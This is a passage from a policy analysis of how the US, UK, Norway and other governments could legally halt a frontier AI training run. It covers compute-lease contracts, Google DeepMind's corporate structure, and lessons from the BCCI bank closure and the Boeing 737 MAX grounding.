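Suppose the example company's parent has agreed to pay a Norwegian supplier the kroner equivalent of $1 billion a year for five years, into a bank in Oslo. English law governs the contract, which has a force majeure clause like OpenAI's. At the start of the term, the US orders the parent to stop training everywhere, and Norway does nothing.

- **Illegality fails.** The US order does not forbid the payments, and they are legal in Norway. If the president also barred the parent from paying, which the 1977 emergency powers act might allow, the parent would be like the Hungarian debtor in *Kleinwort*.
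- **Frustration probably fails.** The supplier is still offering what it promised, and the parent may be able to use the machines for permitted work or find someone else who wants them. Its argument would be stronger if the contract allowed only frontier training and banned subletting.
- **Force majeure fails**, because the clause does not excuse payments and the supplier can still perform.

The parent therefore owes the full $5 billion. If it refuses to pay and the supplier ends the contract, the supplier can claim its losses but must take reasonable steps to reduce them. If the supplier finds a new customer at $800 million a year, the claim falls to about $200 million a year, or $1 billion in total. Chips are scarce, so the supplier might lose even less. But a US order halting every American developer would leave many suppliers looking for new customers at the same time.

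The supplier could probably also collect, because with an English judgment it could pursue the parent's property in England, including the parent's shares in the UK subsidiary.

If Norway orders the data center to cut the power, the result is reversed, and the loss would fall on the supplier and perhaps its lenders. *Ralli Bros* protects the supplier, which can no longer lawfully provide the capacity in Norway. The parent stops paying for what it does not receive, and a clause in the contract lets it cancel after 30 days. Without such a clause, a long enough shutdown would frustrate the contract, as happened in the reservoir case. The parent could then recover rent it had paid in advance, less an allowance for the supplier's expenses.

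If a narrower Norwegian order banned frontier training but let the machines keep running, the parent would probably still owe the rent, because the supplier could still offer the machines for other work.

A temporary US halt of 60 days would cost the parent about $164 million in rent for machines it could not use for training. The halt would take up only 3% of the five-year term, far too little to end the contract under the doctrine of frustration. In 1981 the House of Lords refused to release a tenant from a ten-year warehouse lease in Hull, although the city council had closed the only access road for about 20 months.

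If New York law governs the contract, an order that only forbids training gives the same result as in England, and the parent keeps paying. If the US government also forbids the payments, a New York court would probably excuse the parent from paying while the ban lasted, and would be very unlikely to order an American company to break American law. An English court would probably order the parent to pay.

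### What the bill does to a company's willingness to stop

The parent owes about $2.7 million a day in rent whether or not it obeys the halt. In a short halt, the rent alone therefore gives it no reason to keep training, though it loses the use of the machines by stopping. A long halt is more dangerous because the parent keeps owing rent without the revenue it expected from the model. A company that expected to run out of money within a year would have much more reason to fight the order or look for a way around it.

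The law also gives developers a reason to wait for a formal order, preferably one addressed to the supplier. OpenAI delayed GPT 5.6 at the government's request, but a developer that idled its rented chips in response to such a request would still owe the rent. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to ask for a written order first, which could delay the halt by days in an emergency.

Governments could reduce that delay by ordering the data center to stop at the same time, where they have authority over it. Developers and suppliers could also agree in advance that an official halt suspends the fees and adds the lost time to the end of the contract. In the 60-day example, the supplier would then receive its $164 million late rather than lose it. Its lenders would still want to be paid on schedule and would probably charge more for the risk.

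Who pays also affects how the host state reacts. As long as the American parent keeps paying, an American company bears the cost of the US halt, and Norway has little reason to object on the supplier's behalf. If the US government forbade the payments, the Norwegian supplier would lose $1 billion a year, might default on its loans, and would complain to its own ministers. A US government that wanted Norway to stay out of the dispute would therefore have good reason to let the payments continue.

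## Which government could stop Google DeepMind's frontier work?

The United States could stop nearly all of Google DeepMind's frontier work, because Google's American companies control the staff, the chips and the models. But the US government has no law written for halting a training run, so for now it would have to rely on export controls or on Google's cooperation. The UK could bar the London staff from the work and slow it down, perhaps by weeks or months, but Google could continue in America. The EU could take a finished model off its own market.

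### Who owns and employs Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. It began in London in 2010 as DeepMind, an independent company that Google bought in 2014. The founders spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more autonomy, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which was based in California.

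"Google DeepMind" is now the name of a business unit, and several companies own parts of it or employ its people. The main British company is DeepMind Technologies Limited. Its Companies House register entry, *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, shows that its immediate owner is another UK company, DeepMind Holdings, which can appoint and remove its directors. Google LLC, in California, and Alphabet, the group's American parent, are further up the ownership chain.

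DeepMind Technologies resembles the example company's UK subsidiary, except that it has no staff of its own. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce. Those companies charged DeepMind about £1 billion for staff and related costs that year. All of DeepMind's revenue, £1.3 billion, came from doing research for the rest of the group.

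It also has almost no equipment. At the end of 2024, its computers had a book value of zero and its furniture was worth £176,000. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 840 kilowatts. That is plausible for offices, but a frontier training run can draw more than 100 megawatts.

Google UK probably employs DeepMind's London staff. In May 2026, a company spokesperson said Google UK had received a union's request to represent "Google DeepMind UK employees", according to Nolan (2026), *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The headcounts are also consistent with this. Google UK had 7,029 staff in 2024, according to City AM's *Google UK cuts 400 jobs as turnover nears £3bn*, and Google has about 7,000 employees in the UK, including DeepMind's, according to Devdiscourse's *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers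 talks via conciliation body*.

DeepMind's accounts give no headcount, so it is less clear how many of those 7,000 work for Google DeepMind. The union bid would cover about 1,000 people. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, describes them as staff in product-focused roles, so the London total may be higher. An online encyclopedia entry, *Google DeepMind*, puts the worldwide total at about 6,000 in 2025. If both figures are roughly right, London has at least a sixth of the staff.

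### Where Google leads and trains Gemini

Google moved control of Gemini from London to California over the past year. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it from London, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist on August 5, 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini's development and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu had already moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and oversight of Gemini moved with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*.

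Google is still expanding in London, however. On November 24 it announced that it planned to buy 6 Pancras Square, a building in King's Cross (Alessi, 2026, *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*).

Google opened its first wholly owned and operated UK data center in September 2025 at Waltham Cross, just north of London. A separate British subsidiary controls the site, and Google later put £775 million into that subsidiary, according to City AM's *Exclusive: Google makes fresh $1bn cash injection into UK data centre subsidiary*. Google's *Our new Waltham Cross data center* (2025) describes the site as a way to meet demand for services such as Google Cloud, Search and Maps. That suggests it mainly serves customers, though Google could use some of its chips for research.

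Google's report on Gemini 2.5 does not give the training location, and Google's 2026 test of training across distant regions used only American sites. Google has data centers in several EU countries, including Ireland, Belgium and Finland, but no public evidence shows that a Gemini training run has depended on a site outside the US.

### What each government could stop

The table shows how existing powers, and the British cyber power that Parliament was still considering in late November 2026, would apply to Google DeepMind. The speeds are estimates, and a legal challenge could slow any of these measures.

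| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent company** | Could ask Google to pause, within hours. An order to stop training would probably need a new law, which would take months | Could not enforce an order in California, but could penalize Google's British companies, over months | Could fine Google for ignoring a request about a model on the EU market, over months |
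| **London staff** | An export-control letter could cut off foreign nationals' access to weights and code the same day | Emergency regulations could ban the work within days, for up to 30 days at a time | No power |
| **Chips** | Could reassign American chips to defense work under the Defense Production Act, probably in weeks | Emergency regulations could close Waltham Cross within days. The planned cyber power could act as fast, but only on a compromise or the threat of one | Member states could close sites on their own territory under national emergency laws, in days or weeks |
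| **Weights and code** | An export-control letter could keep them in the country from the same day | Emergency regulations could seize any copy in Britain within days | Member states might seize local copies under national emergency laws, in days or weeks |
| **Market access** | Could ask Google to delay a release, within days, or bar foreign users by letter the same day | No general power today. The planned power could stop essential services from using a model, once regulations are in force | The Commission could request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, probably in weeks or months |

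Britain's emergency powers would be weaker in practice than they look in the table, because a training run that had not yet caused harm might not count as an emergency.

The planned cyber power has a different weakness, because the maximum fine would normally depend only on the turnover of the company given the direction. At Waltham Cross, that company would be the data center subsidiary. Even if Google UK's turnover of £2.89 billion counted instead, the 10% maximum would be £289 million, which Alphabet could easily afford.

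### Estimating how much work continues

A halt affects chips and researchers differently, so it makes sense to estimate them separately. The estimates below use four assumptions:

- London's researchers do 25% of the work on frontier models. This is more than their minimum share of the staff, because the 1,000 in the union bid may not be all of them.
- Everyone else works in the United States. This overstates the American share, since Google DeepMind also has researchers in cities such as Paris and Zurich.
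- Of the US-based researchers, 30% are foreign nationals without green cards, while all the London researchers are foreign nationals.
- The United States has 90% of the chips available for training, the UK has 2% and other countries have 8%.

Only the first has much evidence behind it. The other three are guesses, and anyone with better figures can redo the arithmetic.

| What happens | Chips still available | Research still under way |
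|---|---|---|
| US orders Google to stop everywhere | 0% | 0% |
| US order covers only American sites and staff | 10% | 25% |
| US letter bars all foreign nationals from weights and code | 100% | 53% |
| UK bars London staff and closes Waltham Cross | 98% | 75%, rising to 88% |
| Both halt, and the US lifts its order first | 98% | 75%, rising to 88% |
| Both halt, and the UK lifts its order first | 0% | 0% |

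The last two rows cover the period between the first restart and the second. The 88% figure applies once American colleagues have taken on half of London's work, a handover that might take about three months.

### If the US halts and the UK does not

If Congress passed a halt law and the government ordered Google to stop frontier work everywhere, Google's engineers in California could cancel the jobs and disable the London accounts within hours. They would not need DeepMind Technologies' directors to agree, because that company has neither the employees nor the chips.

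British ministers who wanted the work to continue would have few means of continuing it. They could take over the Waltham Cross data centre, but a training run with 60 days left would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years, on 2% of the chips. They would also need the training code and a full checkpoint, and Google may not keep either in Britain.

If the American order covered only sites and staff in the United States, Google could lawfully continue abroad, but the tenth of its chips located there would take 600 days to finish the same run. Few companies would defy the spirit of their own government's order for such a slow result.

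An export-control letter is more realistic today, because the Commerce Department has already used one against Anthropic. A letter to Google could require a license for any foreign national to access Gemini's weights or source code. It would probably have a stronger legal basis than the Anthropic order, because researchers who train a model may handle the code and weights directly.

Google could also obey such a letter more precisely than Anthropic did, because an employer checks its workers' right to work and can find out their nationality. It could lock out foreign staff by the evening and keep the training run going.

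The letter would therefore disrupt research without halting any chips. The 25% of research done in London would stop, as would 30% of the 75% done in the United States, leaving about 53% of the total. If the government exempted foreign staff after two weeks, as it did for Anthropic's use of Mythos 5, Google would lose just under a week's worth of research. The run might still stall if something went wrong and the rule barred the only people who understood the problem from working on it.

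A narrower letter that covered only the weights would stop less work. London staff might still send questions to a model on American servers and study the answers, because the government has only a weak argument that ordinary use is an export. They could also design experiments for American colleagues to run.

### If the UK halts and the US does not

British officials would first have to address the order to the right company. An order to DeepMind Technologies alone would not stop the research, because that company has no research staff, only two directors and some furniture. The order would have to bind Google UK, if that is the employer, or apply directly to anyone in Britain who does the research.

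If ministers successfully banned frontier research in London for 30 days, Google would keep at least 98% of its training capacity and 75% of its research. Even if nobody in California took over any of London's work, Google would lose the equivalent of seven and a half days of the whole organization's research. Ministers would have to renew the ban several times to cause a serious delay.

Google would spend that time moving the work. It could immediately reassign projects to people already in the United States, but visas for the London staff would take weeks or months. Some researchers might take the train to Google's Paris office, where Britain could not easily enforce its ban.

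The 75% estimate could be too optimistic because it treats all the work as interchangeable. If half of Gemini's projects each depended on someone in London who couldn't be replaced within a month, research would fall to about 50%. The recent departures make this more plausible. Constantin reports that Kavukcuoglu is the only Gemini co-lead still at Google, so there may be fewer senior people in California who could take over.

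The US government would have its own reasons to help Google continue. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The US government would not need to order Google to continue, since Google could do so without breaking British law.

### If both halt and then disagree about restarting

Suppose both governments stop all frontier work on the same day. The US lifts its order after 60 days, but the UK waits until day 150 because its testers aren't satisfied. Google can restart with 98% of its chips on day 60. A training run with 60 days left would finish on about day 121, a month before British officials agreed it was safe to resume.

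If the UK lifted its order first, almost no frontier work would resume until day 150. London's researchers could return to the office, but the American order would still keep them from the chips and models they needed. Which government lifts its halt first therefore matters far more to Britain than to the United States.

Britain's testers would also depend on American cooperation. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) in December 2025, promises the UK AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models and a fuller exchange of information on signs of accelerating AI progress and emerging security risks. These commitments could give ministers early warning of a dangerous model and a way to examine it during a halt.

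But the agreement is about cooperation and gives Britain no power to stop Google DeepMind's work. It lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so Google could refuse access during a dispute without breaking any contract. Google LLC of Mountain View made the promises, and an American order would bind it directly. Under an export-control letter like Anthropic's, Google would need a US license to let the institute's foreign staff use the model, even if British ministers were waiting for the results.

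### Does London give Britain real leverage?

There is a good case that the British government has leverage over Google DeepMind. Few people can advance frontier AI, and Google evidently values the ones in London, since it is buying them another building. A long ban could lose Google some of these people as well as a few weeks of work, because those with families in London might join a rival or leave the field instead of moving to California. Google would want to avoid that, so ministers might get concessions, such as an extra safety test or a pause before the next stage of training, just by raising the possibility of an order.

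The staff are already testing similar leverage. Their campaign against Google's military contracts includes plans for research strikes, in which employees would refuse to work on core products such as Gemini. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% backed the bid for union recognition. After talks with the company failed, the unions applied on November 12 to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to trigger a wider ballot. A long strike would be the best available evidence of how much Gemini depends on London, because Google would lose the same people it would lose under a British halt.

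In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and pressured the company into abandoning it. But former and current employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs have since weakened their position. The 2018 protest also involved staff across the company, so it is weak evidence of what London staff could achieve alone.

The opposing view, that only the United States has decisive control, is better supported by who owns DeepMind and where its computers are. Google's leaders, most of its chips and probably most of its researchers are in America. A British halt would also hurt Britain, where Google has promised to invest £5 billion over two years. The longer a ban lasted, the more reason Google would have to move projects permanently to California, and each move would weaken later British threats. Ministers could credibly threaten a short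 ban in a real emergency, but Google might doubt that they would sustain one for a year.

Neither government can currently count on stopping a Gemini training run quickly by formal order. The quickest formal tool on the American side, the export-control letter, would not stop the run itself. The US could fill that gap with one statute, but no British statute could put the American data centers within reach of British officials.

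In July 2026, while still chief executive, Hassabis proposed a U.S.-led AI standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American brokers under government supervision. Under the plan described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whichever country it came from.

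Those tests would control releases, so a developer could still train a model and use it internally. Under the plan, the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew, which is more relevant to a halt. Hassabis wanted it operating by the end of the year and had briefed European officials as well as the Trump administration. But the body would answer to the US government, so Britain would need a separate agreement to have any say in when a slowdown at Google DeepMind began or ended.

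## Can governments agree in advance whose stop order prevails?

Governments can settle much of this in advance, as they have in banking and aviation, but neither field always puts one government's orders above another's. Bank supervisors expect the home state to lead, and let a host state act alone if the home state fails to. In aviation, each state decides for its own aircraft and airspace. For AI, no public agreement commits the United States, the United Kingdom or China to honor another government's halt order.

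### Home and host supervisors

A bank with offices in many countries can escape scrutiny if each supervisor assumes that another is watching it. The Basel Committee divided the work among supervisors in the 1975 Basel Concordat. Its 1983 revision, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks’ Foreign Establishments*, starts from the principle that no foreign office of a bank should escape supervision. Which supervisor has the main responsibility depends on whether the office is a branch or a subsidiary.

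| What supervisors check | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency: do its assets exceed its debts? | Home | Home and host |
| Liquidity: can it pay what it owes on time? | Host | Host |
| Exposure to foreign currencies | Home and host | Home and host |

The home supervisor also monitors the group as a whole. A host that considers the home supervisor inadequate should discourage the bank from operating in its territory, or forbid it if the law allows. The Concordat was nonbinding guidance on how to monitor banks, and it did not cover who could close them.

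The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how easily a group could avoid this system. It had about 380 offices in nearly 70 countries, a holding company in Luxembourg and senior managers in Abu Dhabi, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (1992). Luxembourg did not supervise holding companies, so no home supervisor was responsible for the whole group, as two US Federal Reserve officials explained in *BCCI Impropriety Felt Worldwide* in The Christian Science Monitor.

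Supervisors from the UK, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain began meeting about BCCI in May 1988, according to Hansard (1991). A British inquiry later found that the Bank of England had still relied for too long on Luxembourg to take the lead (Hansard, 1992).

In the end a host state, Britain, started the closure. On June 24, 1991, the Bank of England received a draft auditors' report alleging widespread fraud. It consulted a few other supervisors, and on July 5 authorities in Britain, Luxembourg, the Cayman Islands, New York and California moved against BCCI. Luxembourg then asked the other host supervisors to take consistent action. Hong Kong closed its local unit only after BCCI's Abu Dhabi owner refused to support it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BCCI Troubles Spark Hong Kong Protest* (1991). BCCI was still open in Pakistan in August.

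The Bank of England gave BCCI's main shareholders no effective warning of the closure, and the inquiry agreed with that decision. Telling other supervisors early is also risky, because people connected with a failing bank might find out and withdraw their money. But a supervisor who hears too late may leave a branch open while the others close, which also lets some creditors get their money out at the expense of the rest. An AI halt would pose the same difficulty. The example company could copy the latest checkpoint out of Slough if it heard about a British order a day early, and its machines in Norway would keep running if the Norwegian government heard a day late.

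After BCCI collapsed, supervisors tried to identify weak home supervision before a bank opened abroad. Under the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups and Their Cross-Border Establishments* (1992), both the home and host supervisors must consent to a new foreign office. The host should first check that the home supervisor can oversee the whole group. If it can't, the host should refuse consent or take on full supervision of the local office. A later BIS paper found that hosts still had no common standard for judging home supervisors.

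### Planning for a bank's failure

After Lehman's collapse, when regulators in each country froze local assets, governments wanted a plan for each large bank. In 2011, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, adopted standards that require a crisis management group for every bank whose failure could threaten the global financial system. The group includes supervisors, central banks, finance ministries and the authorities that would wind the bank down, from the home state and the most important host states. Senior officials review the plan at least once a year.

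The FSB standards give the home state the leading role but not the final say. Host states should have a fast procedure for giving effect to the home state's measures. In exceptional cases a host can act on its own, if the home state does nothing or takes too little account of the host's financial stability. The host should notify and consult the home state first, and the home state should do the same for hosts before it takes a major step.

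The standards also advise against laws that automatically trigger action in one country when another intervenes. The BIS's BCCI paper had given the example of a host country whose law might force it to liquidate a branch when the home country only wanted to put the bank under temporary management. A similar AI law could force Norway to cut the power immediately when the United States wanted the company to save a checkpoint first.

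According to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026), communication within the crisis management groups generally worked during the 2023 bank failures, but authorities outside the groups had problems with the timing, method and content of the information they received. In January 2026 the FSB added advice on this to its *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2021). A similar group for AI might leave out a state like Norway, which only hosts leased machines, even though a fifth of the run takes place there.

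Governments may still not follow the plan. The FSB's decisions are not legally binding, and it still lists getting countries to recognize one another's measures as an unsolved problem. But officials who have met every year know whom to call and what the other side is likely to do.

### Who could ground the Boeing 737 MAX?

Aviation law gives several states the power to stop the same type of aircraft. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its annexes, the state of design, whose regulator certifies the type, sends safety information to the others. The state of registry, where a plane is registered, decides whether it is fit to fly. Every state also controls its own airspace and can close it in an emergency. States normally accept one another's certificates, so most regulators relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

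On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed all 157 people aboard, less than five months after a Lion Air MAX had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded its MAX fleet the next day. By March 12, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Australia, Singapore, Britain and others had taken similar action, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019). That evening the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, suspended the MAX in Europe as a precaution. It issued one directive for the aircraft in Europe and another for foreign airlines' commercial flights into, within or out of the EU.

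The FAA's acting head said on March 12 that the agency had no basis for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, but reversed that position the next day after President Trump called for an emergency order (The Regulatory Review, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). By then Canada had joined some 40 other countries in barring the plane, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two crashes (WHYY, *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*). The FAA (2019) gave similar reasons in its order, along with new evidence from the wreckage. The order applied only to American operators and flights in US territory, so even the US, as the state of design, did not ground the planes worldwide by itself.

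The return to service took much longer. The FAA cleared the redesigned plane on November 18, 2020. Canada and the EU followed in January 2021, after doing their own reviews and adding some conditions. For example, EASA temporarily barred autopilot use for certain high-precision landings. China set its terms in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The Chinese regulator had raised safety concerns, but trade tension with the United States may also have contributed to the delay.

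### Three possible rules for AI

Governments could choose one of three rules for halting a training run: the home state decides for every site, each state decides for its own territory, or the strictest order applies everywhere until all the governments agree to restart.

Aviation mostly uses the territorial rule, and it worked fairly well for the MAX. Closing European airspace to the plane protected people in Europe regardless of what Washington did. A British halt at Slough would not protect Britain in the same way, because the other sites could finish the model and its effects could still reach Britain. A training run is more like a failing bank, which can damage countries that have closed the bank's local branches.

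The home-state rule could stop the example company within hours, because its engineers in California can cancel jobs at every site. The territorial rule would require three separate decisions. Under the strictest-order rule, any one government can start the halt, but it lasts until the last government is satisfied. If this rule had applied to the Boeing 737 MAX, American airlines would have waited at least another year after the FAA cleared the plane to fly.

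Suppose British testers misread a result and take ten days to discover their mistake. If the home state decides, Britain can only warn the United States, and the run continues unless American officials make the same mistake. If each state controls its own territory, the Slough site closes for ten days and the run finishes three days late. If the strictest order prevails, the whole run stops and finishes at least ten days late.

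If the danger is real and the US government refuses to act, the company finishes its run in 60 days under the home-state rule. Under the territorial rule, Britain can delay completion until day 86, or until day 120 if Norway also orders a halt. Only the strictest-order rule would stop the run, and that would require the US government to obey an order it disagreed with.

To illustrate the tradeoff, assume that the three governments judge independently, and that each has a 5% chance of ordering a halt by mistake and a 70% chance of recognizing a real danger in time. Under the territorial rule, each government's order stops only the work on its own soil.

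| Rule | Chance that mistakes stop the whole run | Chance that a real danger leaves a site running |
|---|---|---|
| Home state decides | 5% | 30% |
| Each state decides for its own territory | 0.01% | 66% |
| Strictest order prevails | 14% | 3% |

The percentages are invented, but the three rules would rank in the same order with any other percentages between 0 and 100. Sharing evidence would narrow the gaps between the rules, because governments looking at the same test results would tend to be right or wrong together.

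The strictest-order rule is the easiest to misuse. Norway could hold up an American company's run to win a trade concession, and every additional host state would gain the same veto. The company would probably respond by leaving countries it didn't trust. The home-state rule lets Washington favor its own side, as it did in June 2026 when it restored access to American users first. A territorial halt gives a state less power over others, and some of the losses fall on its own workers and suppliers. But the United States would have to give up its current ability to order the parent to switch off machines abroad.

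A combination would probably work better than any single rule. Any of the three governments could stop the whole run for perhaps seven days if it immediately gave the others its evidence. After that, each host could keep its own site closed, but the run could resume elsewhere unless the home state agreed to extend the halt. Britain could then delay the run until about day 93 against American wishes. Banning repeat halts based on the same evidence would prevent a host from renewing its halt every week. This arrangement would not stop a home state determined to finish the model, but it would give the others a week to change its mind. The FAA changed its position on the MAX in a day, although political pressure may have mattered as much as the evidence.

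### What governments have agreed on for AI

The EU has a limited version of the strictest-order rule. Under Article 79 of its AI Act, a national regulator can restrict or withdraw an AI system that poses a risk and notify the other member states. If neither they nor the European Commission objects within three months, the other national regulators must also restrict the system. This process applies to systems on the market, not to training runs, and the example company would finish its run before the objection period ended.

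Governments outside the EU have agreed on much less. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States, Britain and Norway signed in 2024, requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a ban or moratorium, but not to enforce another party's. The United States gave its allies no notice before its June 2026 order took effect, and no treaty required it to. Perez surveyed forty AI instruments and found that none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or what evidence to preserve.

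Most proposals address only part of the problem. Perez recommends giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a stop depends. Amodei's September 2026 plan would place evaluators inside developers and coordinate checks as models reach new levels of capability. If host states could see the evaluators' results, they would not have to rely on Washington's assurance that a run was safe, but sharing the results would not settle who could stop the run.

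*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted publicly in July 2025) goes further, proposing that developers notify their own governments before a frontier training run and that runs that break the rules "should be halted". An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor the national systems. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. This restriction would put more pressure on Norway than on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

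*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes a more modest proposal, similar to the banking rule. It recommends that Britain rely on credible safety assurances from foreign regulators but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. Britain could do this without waiting for a treaty, but it would still need American cooperation to stop the 50% of the example company's run that takes place in the United States.
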